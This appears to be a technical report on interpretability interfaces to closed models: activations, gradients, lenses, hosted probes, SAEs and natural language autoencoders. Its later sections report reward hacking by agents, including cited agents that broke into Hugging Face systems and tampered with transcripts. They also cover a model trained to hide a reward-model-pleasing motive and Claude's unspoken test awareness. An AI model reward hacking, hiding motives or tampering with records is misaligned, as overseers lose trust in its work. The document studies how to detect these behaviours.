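Exact patches can also correct the estimates directly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that most errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error and added it to the estimates they hadn't checked. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

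The gains were larger over many prompts of the same kind, because each component tends to have similar errors from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues learned corrections on some prompts that reduced the error in average effects on fact recall by 75% to 79% on others. They tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the result holds for frontier models. If it does, a developer could offer gradients and a limited number of exact patches, and researchers would get much of the accuracy of exhaustive patching with a small part of the computation.

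### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how features activate one another as a model gets from one prompt to its output. Building one requires computing gradients and training new components. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method on an 18-layer language model.

The first step is to train transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. The researchers used "cross-layer" transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several later MLPs. They then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoders for the MLPs. For each prompt, they also fixed the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run.

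After these changes, each active feature affects later ones linearly. A backward pass through the replacement model therefore gives the exact strength of each connection, without the errors of attribution patching. However, the replacement model may not compute its answer in the same way as the original. To test this, researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph, which requires write access.

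Attribution graphs are difficult to offer to outsiders because they rely on transcoders, and training a transcoder requires the inputs and outputs of the MLPs for a great many tokens. A researcher could use those pairs to work out weights with the algebra in the previous section. The finished transcoder is also an approximate copy of part of the model. A developer that wants to protect its weights would do better to train the transcoders itself, run the replacement model on its own machines and give researchers the graphs.

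### Weight analysis

Unlike activations and gradients, weights show connections that hold for every prompt. Each neuron in an MLP has input weights, which determine what it responds to, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. A researcher can compare either set with a feature's direction. If the two point the same way, the neuron probably reads or writes that feature.

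In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers sorted SAE features into six equal groups by how closely each was tied to a few particular words. They then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If the matches were spread evenly, each group would get about 17% of the neurons. In some layers, the group most closely tied to words got 42%, and the group least tied to them got 6%.

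A developer could run such a comparison for outsiders, who would submit directions and get back how closely each one matches each neuron. But each match gives one equation for the neuron's input weights, so in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 well-chosen directions would reveal every neuron's input weights, apart from their overall size. Returning only a summary, such as the share of neurons in each group, would be much safer.

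### The Jacobian lens: building it and using it

The same Anthropic paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which improves on the logit lens. Building the lens requires a very large number of gradients, but using it requires only activations and one matrix per layer.

The lens measures how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final vectors, at the same token and at all later ones, and averages this over many prompts. The result for layer ℓ is a matrix:

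J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The output is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. None of the arithmetic appeared in the text. When they applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly", the top words went from "arithmetic" in the earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, before switching to the rest of "crookedly" in the last few layers.

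Gradients seem to be worth computing here. The tuned lens also uses one linear map per layer, but researchers train it on activations to predict the model's final output, with no backward pass through the model. In *Verbalizable Representations*, it did worse than the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps like "nine" because it tended to give the final answer instead. The J-lens did best on all six sets of prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, suggests a reason. A map fitted to activations also picks up whatever usually occurs with a concept, whereas a gradient measures the effect of slightly increasing the concept.

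Building the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the residual stream vector. Each pass fills in one row of every layer's matrix. Llama 3.1 8B's vector has 4,096 numbers, so Anthropic's usual 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens would take about 4 million backward passes. Anthropic found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses, and these would take about 41,000 passes. According to the review, this is feasible even on frontier models.

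A researcher who cared about only a few words could use fewer backward passes. The lens's direction for a word is that word's row of W_U J_ℓ, which takes one backward pass per prompt to compute. For 100 words and ten prompts, she would need 1,000 passes.

Using the finished lens takes little computation by comparison. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* worked out the added computation for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). Checking every activation in five layers against 1,000 chosen words added less than 2% to a forward pass. Scoring the full vocabulary at those layers added about 90%, mostly because of the multiplication by W_U.

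A developer could therefore build the lens once. It could then publish the matrices and let researchers apply them to activations from its interface, or keep both the matrices and the activations and return only the words. People already share finished lenses for open-weight models. *Jacobian Lens*, a folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains a collection that anyone can load. This shows that one party can build a lens and others can use it, though a closed developer would still have to decide to offer one.

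The J-lens's successor, the J++ lens, has the same division. Anthropic described it in October 2026. It groups similar activations at each layer, fits a separate matrix to each group and combines the matrices with learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The result is again one linear map per layer, so a service built for the J-lens could switch to the J++ lens by replacing its matrices. Anthropic reported that the new lens found intermediate steps more reliably, but asked readers to treat the update like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

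Building the J++ lens requires more access than building the original. The grouping requires activations in bulk, and the method also uses a change to the backward pass from another variant, the R-lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* explains that the R-lens changes only the rules for computing gradients and leaves the forward pass unchanged. An endpoint that returned ordinary gradients wouldn't be enough, so the developer would have to let researchers change those rules or build the lens for them.

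Researchers with access to a hosted lens would still need raw activations. The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, so it has no direction for "blackmail", which Claude's vocabulary splits into several. A small number of lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance. In one test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, sentences in the past tense shifted the output of a probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A researcher with activations could have trained that probe, but one with only the lens would probably have concluded that the model wasn't tracking tense.

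The reviewer replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but expects the lens to give many false positives and to miss some important things. The evidence from small models is weaker. On GPT-2 Medium, the unadjusted J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, although a simple adjustment fixed this at one of the middle layers. But next-token prediction is a poor test of a lens meant to find other things, and the J-lens also did badly on it in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

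### Methods and the operations they need

The table assumes that the interface returns log-probabilities and that the developer adds the four operations from left to right. The last column gives the operation that makes each method possible.

| Method | Read activations | Write activations | Gradients | Weights | Possible once the developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | No | No | No | Reading |
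| Logit lens | Yes | No | No | W_U, which the developer can apply | Reading |
| SAE training | In bulk | No | No | No | Reading |
| Using a finished J-lens or J++ lens | Yes | No | No | W_U, which the developer can apply | Reading, plus the matrices |
| Ablation to zero | No | Yes | No | No | Writing |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | No | No | Writing |
| Attribution patching | Yes | No | Yes | No | Gradients |
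| Attribution patching with midpoint gradients or exact checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Gradients |
| Building a J-lens | No | No | In bulk | No | Gradients |
| Building a J++ lens | In bulk | No | In bulk, with altered rules | No | Gradients, if researchers can alter the backward pass |
| Attribution graphs | In bulk | Yes, to check them | Yes, in the replacement model | No, if the developer runs the replacement model | Gradients, plus trained transcoders |
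| Weight analysis | No | No | No | Yes | Weights |

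## Endpoints that return activations and gradients

The simplest interface to a closed model's internals would be an ordinary API call that returned activations as well as text. This would be a fixed-function endpoint, where researchers choose from a list of operations set by the provider. It would support probes and the other read-only methods in the table above. Open-source serving software already returns activations from open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters, so most of the engineering problems have known solutions.

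### From request to reply

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe that detects lies in a closed model with 80 layers. Her request might specify:

- Model: the exact version, because any update changes the activations.
- Prompts: 1,000 short statements, half of them false.
- Layer: 40, meaning the residual stream after layer 40's MLP has added its output.
- Positions: the last token of each statement.
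- Precision: two bytes per number.

The server splits each statement into tokens and starts the forward pass. When layer 40 finishes, the software copies the vector for each statement's last token into spare memory. It could then stop and save about half the computation, since the user hasn't asked for any text.

The reply needs to contain the tokens as well as the vectors, because chat services add formatting tokens around a user's prompt and the last token may not be part of her statement. According to *Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, saves a file for each request with the token IDs and an array of activations, arranged by token, layer and position in the vector. vLLM can also save the last layer's output, but a provider may withhold it, because a researcher who also had log-probabilities could use the algebra described earlier to work out most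 of the unembedding matrix W_U.

The copying has to be quick. Moving data from a GPU to the computer's main memory is slow, and a model that waited for each transfer would keep every user waiting. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company, which specialises in interpretability, avoided this with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters:

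1. The software copies the activations to a reserved area on the same GPU, which takes very little time.
2. It adds a short note to a queue, recording where the copy is and which tokens it belongs to.
3. A separate process moves the copy to main memory while the model carries on.
4. Another process sorts the activations by prompt, compresses them and writes them to disk.

### What production serving makes difficult

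A commercial service runs many customers' prompts at once, and the software joins them into one long array. If three users send prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the array has 12 rows, and the second user's activations are in rows 6 to 8. The software may also cut a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate passes. To return the right activations, it has to track the boundaries between prompts and between chunks.

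In 2025, a user reported that SGLang, another open-source serving program, attached activations to the wrong outputs whenever a batch contained more than one prompt. On a commercial service, a similar bug could send one customer's activations to another, and activations contain a lot of information about the text. A provider could avoid this risk by running research requests on separate machines, but it would lose some of the savings from shared hardware.

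Large models also don't fit on one GPU. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the result. If one GPU's part is (1, 0) and another's is (2, 1), the layer's real output is their sum, (3, 1), and neither part means much alone. Goodfire therefore captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results. *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on for vLLM, does the same but copies the vectors from only one GPU, since they are identical on all GPUs at that point.

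Speed optimisations can also make activations harder to capture. A fused kernel is a GPU program that does several steps in one go and never stores the values in between. Serving software also records sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs, and replays them. Capture code that a researcher attaches in the usual way doesn't run during a replay. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on from IBM that solves this by building the capture into the recorded sequence. Goodfire didn't use CUDA graphs, because they mainly help when a model is generating text and Goodfire only needed to run the model over existing text.

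In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, a small change to a large activation can disappear because the format keeps only about eight binary digits. Between 256 and 512, for example, it can represent only even numbers. Many services also store each weight in one byte, which makes the activations differ slightly from the original model's. This is an advantage when studying the deployed product, because the researcher sees the activations that customers' requests produce.

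Caching is the easiest problem to overlook. When a prompt begins with text that the server has recently processed, the server reuses stored results, so there are no new activations to capture for those tokens. In SGLang's *Fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), a user who sent the same prompt several times got back an activation for only one token. A provider could turn caching off for research requests or store the activations as well. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes such a store, with its own memory and an optional list of permitted layers.

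### What current serving software supports

vLLM has had a built-in way to save activations from chosen layers since version 0.18.0. Ko and colleagues' November 2026 claim that vLLM does not let users access a model's internal states is therefore too strong.

vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states builds on its existing support for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. This is faster than generating each token in turn. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) explains that the new feature adds a fake draft model that only stores the activations it receives. A closed developer that uses this kind of speculative decoding must already pass activations to a draft model in production, so it may have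 much of the machinery needed to extract them.

vLLM stores the activations in the same memory system as its cached results, so cached prefixes cause less trouble. By default it saves activations only for the prompt, but a request can include the generated tokens too. Operators have to turn off the splitting of long prompts into chunks. They can also let users choose where the server saves the file, but vLLM's documentation warns that this is safe only for trusted users, who could otherwise write files anywhere on the server. A public endpoint would need stricter controls than software built for a research group's own machines.

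The add-ons capture more than the built-in feature or return it more conveniently. vLLM-Lens, which Alan Cooney developed and the UK government hosts on its GitHub account, returns activations directly in the reply, but only from the residual stream. vLLM Hook can also save the quantities needed to compute attention patterns. DMI captures the widest range of values. ProjectDMX's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* lists residual streams, attention projections, MLP activations and logits among them. This range would be a drawback for a closed developer, because the inputs and outputs of individual components can reveal the weights. The narrower built-in feature is a better template for a public endpoint.

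Capturing activations doesn't have to slow the service much. In a test with 1,000 prompts on a 30-billion-parameter model, generating text and saving one layer's activations for every token with vLLM-Lens took about 20% longer than generating the text alone with vLLM. vLLM-Lens also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples in under four and a half minutes, using the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on four machines.

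### How much data activations take up

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes each, one token's activation at one layer takes

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB.

Activations from all 80 layers take about 1.3 MB per token. A token's text is only a few bytes, so even one layer's activations are thousands of times larger.

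The request for 1,000 last-token vectors would return only 16 MB, so probe training is easy to support. SAE training is harder because it needs far more data. Activations from one layer for 500 million tokens come to about 8 TB, which takes 18 hours to download at one gigabit per second. Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking covered 3 billion tokens and produced 33 TB after compression. It used ten machines with eight GPUs each, which together processed 140,000 tokens per second and finished in about six hours. At that speed, processing 500 million tokens would take about an hour, far less than the 18-hour download.

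In a smaller example from Schmitt-Ulms, the data for 8,000 tokens at four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 268 MB. Schmitt-Ulms considered this too much to put in an ordinary reply, so vLLM writes the data to a file and returns the file's location.

The provider can reduce these volumes by returning fewer layers, fewer positions or less precise numbers. It can also pool the activations, which means combining the vectors from many tokens into one, usually their average. This table assumes that the 500 million tokens come from 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each:

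| What the server returns | Total size |
|---|---|
| All 80 layers, every token | 655 TB |
| One layer, every token | 8.2 TB |
| One layer, every token, one byte per number | 4.1 TB |
| One layer, average for each document | 8.2 GB |
| One probe score per token | 1 GB |
| One probe score per document | 1 MB |

Choosing positions also saves time on the server. *vLLM Hook* reports that capturing only the last token caused less delay than vLLM's built-in method, and that the delay didn't grow with the length of the prompt.

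What a researcher loses through pooling depends on her method. For a probe with direction w, the score of the average activation equals the average of the scores:

w · mean(h) = mean(w · h)

A linear probe for a document's general subject works just as well on pooled activations, but a probe for lies may not. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 2 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.02, and the lie is almost undetectable. SAE training needs activations for individual tokens, so it can't use pooling to make the download much smaller. The practical options are to download terabytes of activations or run the training on the provider's machines.

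### Hosted probes

In the smallest useful design, the researcher uploads a vector w and names a layer, and the server returns only the probe's score, w · h, for each token, not the activation h itself.

Running a probe on a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for the model's forward pass. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read and judged the text. The probes used about a million times less computation because they reused activations the monitored model had already produced.

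The researcher still has to find w. She could train it on a small download of raw activations, like the 16 MB above, or upload labelled examples and have the server compute w as the difference between the two groups' average activations.

One example program in the vLLM Hook software reads the activation at the last token of an agent's prompt, before the agent acts, and estimates the probability that the agent's next action will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. It returns this probability and a verdict.

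Hosted probes give activations limited protection, because a researcher can reconstruct an activation from the scores. If the activation is (3, 1, −0.5) and she uploads (1, 0, 0), the score is 3, the activation's first number. Uploading (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives her the other two. If each activation has 8,192 numbers, 8,192 uploads would recover all of it. A provider that wanted to keep activations private would have to limit the number of vectors per prompt or round the scores. This may not be worth the trouble at a single middle layer, where the risk to the weights is much smaller.

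### An example: probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task without doing what its designer wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. Text monitors can miss it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to work out how to cheat on an evaluation, then tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

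Goodfire studied three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include models that reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory, so the definition is fairly broad. This may help explain the high rates.

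The researchers used the difference-in-means method described earlier, on simple synthetic examples of code, to look for a direction in the models' activations that accompanied this behaviour. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages on which it was most active. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test but not in ordinary use. Another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Neither passage is code, so the direction probably represents something more general than a pattern in the training examples.

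Goodfire reports that probes built this way caught reward hacking that language models reading the chain of thought missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because hacking is so common. Where 96% of rollouts are hacks, a monitor that flags everything is right 96% of the time, so the important number is how often a probe flags an honest rollout.

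An outside researcher could repeat most of this on a closed model with hosted probes. The server would compute the direction from her code examples, then score internet text and the agent's rollouts. Agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens, so returning scores instead of raw activations would greatly reduce the data transferred. At one layer of a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B, a million tokens take up 16 GB as activations and 2 MB as scores. But closed models' APIs usually hide some or all of the reasoning text. If the provider returned scores for the reasoning tokens without their text, she could see that the probe had fired but couldn't check whether it was right.

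Probes may not always be worth the effort. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, trained on arithmetic problems with a deliberate bug in the checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model learned only crude tricks, so the result is weak evidence about large agents that can disguise what they are doing.

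Hosted probes also have to keep working when the model is updated. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model and kept it unchanged while further training made reward hacking more common. The monitor still detected the reward hacking. Qu's method is more complicated than a probe that uses a single direction, because it tracks how activations change over the course of an answer. The later version was still the same model with more training, and a new model with activation vectors of a different length would need a new probe.

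### What a gradient endpoint adds

An endpoint that returns gradients needs everything above and also a number to differentiate, a backward pass and much more memory.

The number the server differentiates can be as simple as the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities. For attribution patching, the researcher could request this by naming the two tokens and giving them the weights 1 and −1. She would also specify the layers and token positions where she wanted the gradient.

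For more complicated measures, she would have to upload code, unless the provider copied a method that commercial services already use for training. Thinking Machines, an AI company, explains it in the documentation for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, and Fireworks AI offers the same exchange:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probabilities.
2. The user's own computer calculates the loss from them and works out how much the loss would change for a small change in each log-probability.
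3. The user sends these rates of change to the server.
4. The server multiplies each log-probability by its rate, adds up the results and differentiates the sum.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −1 for "truth" and −3 for "lie", and the loss is the square of their difference, (−3 − (−1))² = 4. The loss changes at a rate of 4 with respect to the log-probability of "truth" and −4 with respect to that of "lie". The server differentiates 4 × log p(truth) − 4 × log p(lie), with the 4s held fixed. By the chain rule, this expression has the same gradient as the original loss, so the user never has to send the loss itself to the server.

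Tinker keeps gradients on the server and uses them to update the model's weights. A research endpoint would instead return gradients with respect to activations. About half the arithmetic in a full backward pass is for computing weight gradients. The endpoint could skip that half, so its backward pass would take about as much compute as a forward pass.

Memory is the larger problem, because the server would have to keep activations that it normally discards after each layer. For an 8,000-token prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, the residual stream takes up 10.5 GB across all layers, and the values inside each layer take up several times more. The usual solution is to store only the residual stream and recompute the values inside each layer when the backward pass reaches it, which takes roughly as much compute as one more forward pass.

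Optimizations that speed up serving also make gradients harder to compute. Fused kernels written for serving often have no backward version, one-byte numbers can round small gradients to zero, and a cached prefix lacks the stored activations that the backward pass needs. A gradient endpoint would probably be easier to build on the developer's training software, which already runs backward passes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a system that already lets researchers compute gradients on remotely hosted open-weight models, though it does this by running code that its users write.

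The gradient at an activation contains as many values as the activation. For a 100-token prompt, gradients at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B take up 131 MB. The 8,000 attribution-patching estimates calculated from them fit in 16 KB, so a provider has a practical reason to calculate the estimates itself. It also has a security reason to withhold gradients at the end of the model. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final normalised vector is exactly that token's row of the unembedding matrix W_U, so one request for each token in the vocabulary would reveal the whole matrix.

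## Feature dictionaries supplied by the developer compared with raw activations

A developer that didn't want to send out activations could run its own sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them and instead send the active features for each token of a researcher's text, with their strengths and labels. For the activation (3, 1, −0.5), the toy SAE from the first section would give "rabbit, 2.5; rhyme, 0.5".

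A feature dictionary is much easier to read than a list of raw activations, but a researcher using one would see the model only through a tool that the developer built. The developer would have chosen the layer, the number of features, the text used to train them, the labels, and which features to leave out.

### What the reconstruction misses

An activation h is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction h' and an error. The score from a probe with direction w therefore has two parts:

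w · h = w · h' + w · (h − h')

A researcher who gets only features can recover the first part at best. In the toy example, suppose the property she wants to detect depends on the third number, so that w = (0, 0, 1). The true score is −0.5. But the toy SAE has no feature for negative values in that position, so the features give 0, as they would even if the true score were −5.

Researchers can measure the loss in a real SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and testing how well the model then predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that it usually does about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI found a figure of about a tenth for a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,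 cite as evidence that reconstruction errors are too large.

A common measure, "loss recovered", makes the damage from an SAE look much smaller by comparing it with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the SAE, and rises to 12 with the activations at zero. The SAE then "recovers" (12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 97% of the loss, even though an increase of 0.3 could undo most of the benefit of a large training run. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replying to Bushnaq, agreed with the general point but warned that converting such increases in loss into equivalent computing power is difficult.

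A researcher can't tell from any of these figures what is missing. The error could be mostly noise, or it could contain what she is looking for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty at Google DeepMind, where they spent much of 2024 on SAEs. They found designs with lower error, but they couldn't say how much error was acceptable or how a given amount would affect the use of the features.

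### How the developer's choices limit what outsiders can find

One of Anthropic's test models shows how much the layer and the training text matter. Researchers trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, which grade answers during training, and to hide that motive. Made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study taught it 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

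Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this model with their tool for turning activations into text. When they trained the tool on a layer just before the middle, its descriptions mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. When they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. Earlier researchers hadn't found SAE features for reward-model bias in later layers either. An outsider with a dictionary for a late layer might therefore have found the chocolate bias but not the motive behind it.

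Bricken and colleagues had audited the same model earlier, using AI agents with an SAE among their tools. The agents could find the motive when the SAE's training text included the made-up documents, but not when it left them out. An SAE learns features for concepts that come up often in its training text. If a developer trained one mostly on web pages, it might have no features for things that happen only in long agent tasks. A researcher who didn't know what it was trained on could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent those things.

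Even a large dictionary can also be incomplete. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, all from one layer in the middle of the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. For example, Claude could name every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them.

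Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write the labels. To check a label, a model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, adds five more ways to score labels.

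These labels describe what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the output. They can also be wrong about weaker activity. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2023 that weaker activity might reflect unrelated meanings. Ronge and colleagues found a coffee feature that was active on "coffins", the case that gave their paper its title. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably have missed it.

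Finally, the developer can hide features, as Goodfire did when it filtered the features available through its Ember service. A researcher then can't tell whether a feature was inactive, hidden or never in the dictionary. The developer could reduce this problem by reporting, for each token, how much of the activation the visible features don't explain. The researcher would then know when hidden features left her seeing less of the activation, though not which features were missing. In the toy example, the activation's squared length is 3² + 1² + 0.5² = 10.25 and the error's is 0.75, so 7% is unexplained. Hiding "rhyme" would raise this to 15%.

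### What outsiders have received from closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published features of closed models several times, but always for text that they had run in advance:

| Release | Model | What outsiders could see | Could they run new text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feature browser, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features, with passages on which they were active | No |
| OpenAI's feature viewer, 2024 | GPT-4 | Features, with passages on which they were active | No |
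| Anthropic's attribution graphs, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Interactive graphs for prompts that Anthropic had chosen | No |

The 2024 browser let readers look up individual features, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. The 2025 graphs also showed the connections between features. Software for drawing such graphs came out later that year, but it worked only on open-weight models. OpenAI released its trained SAEs only for GPT-2, whose weights were already public.

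These releases gave outsiders examples of what SAEs can find, but not a way to test them. Ronge and colleagues wanted to check Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet but had to use Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs, on the assumption that different models develop similar features. They reproduced the basic feature extraction, but some features behaved unexpectedly, and others on similar themes were almost indistinguishable.

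This is only indirect evidence about Claude, since a better SAE on a larger model might not have these problems. A browser that accepted new text would have allowed a direct test of Claude's features, for instance by entering "coffins" and checking whether the coffee feature activated. A developer could have offered this without revealing any raw activations.

### The case for features and the case for activations

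Cost is a good argument for having the developer supply features. Training an SAE on one layer of a large model can take terabytes of activations, as the previous section showed, and both the training and the labeling cost money. If the developer does this once for everyone, a university group without large computers could start by searching the features for "deception" instead of downloading 8 TB of activations.

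Feature replies are also smaller than raw activations. If 100 features are active on a token and the server sends a four-byte ID and a two-byte strength for each, the reply is 600 bytes, compared with 16 KB for the raw activation at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. But a researcher who already knows what she wants to measure can use a hosted probe, which needs only two bytes, so size isn't a reason for her to prefer features.

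Features may also reveal less about the model than raw activations do, because a researcher needs the features' directions to turn feature strengths back into an approximate activation, and the developer can keep those directions secret. This probably improves security only modestly if the alternative is sharing activations from a single middle layer.

Raw activations support all the read-only methods described earlier, including training an SAE on text that suits the researcher's question. They are also less likely to go out of date. The Jacobian lens and Anthropic's tool for describing activations both appeared in 2026 and read activations directly. A service built in 2024 that returned only SAE features would not have let its users try either one.

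A researcher would need raw activations to check some of the developer's claims. If the service accepts new text, she can test a feature's label by writing passages with and without the concept and seeing when the feature is active. She can't use the feature alone to test whether the model also represents the concept somewhere that the sparse autoencoder missed, but she could train a probe on the raw activations and see whether it detects cases that the feature doesn't.

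In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that hadn't appeared in training. The team expected a probe that used a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar requests better, because the features were supposed to correspond to real concepts, but the probe on raw activations did better. Training the SAE on chat text closed only about half the gap. The team also reports similarly poor results for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

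These results are strong evidence against a service that returns only features, but they come from tasks where the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Nanda and colleagues still think SAEs are useful for discovering the unexpected, which a probe can't do because someone has to decide what to train it on. A sensible service would offer features for exploring and activations, or at least hosted probes, for following up. If a developer could offer only one, activations would be more useful to a well-equipped group, while a small group might get further with features.

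### Natural language autoencoders

The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the list of features with ordinary text. It works in a loop:

1. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of one token's usual vector. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation.
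3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to get closer, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that help it do so.

This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations at that stage, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning.

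The two parts could have developed a private code that looks like ordinary English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

False statements are a bigger problem, and further training did not make them rarer. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. For example, given a passage on Korean history, an NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers also tried to check claims by deleting them one at a time and running the reconstructor on what remained. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the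 effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

A developer that hosted an NLA would have to tell users about these errors, because they differ from an SAE's. An SAE leaves things out, and its labels can mislead, but it applies the same simple calculation to every activation. The verbaliser is a language model, so its descriptions can include things that the activation doesn't contain, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts.

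#### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for signs that Claude suspects a test but does not say so. The researchers used NLAs to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

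Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed Claude's activations towards awareness of a test and fell when they pushed the other way. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but 26% isn't an estimate of how often Claude believed it was in a test. In an evaluation that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than it appeared in Claude's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a long response.

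Anthropic also returned to the version of Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motive. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and used different sets of tools to look for the motive. The NLA and the SAE had both been trained on general text, without the made-up Oxford documents. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

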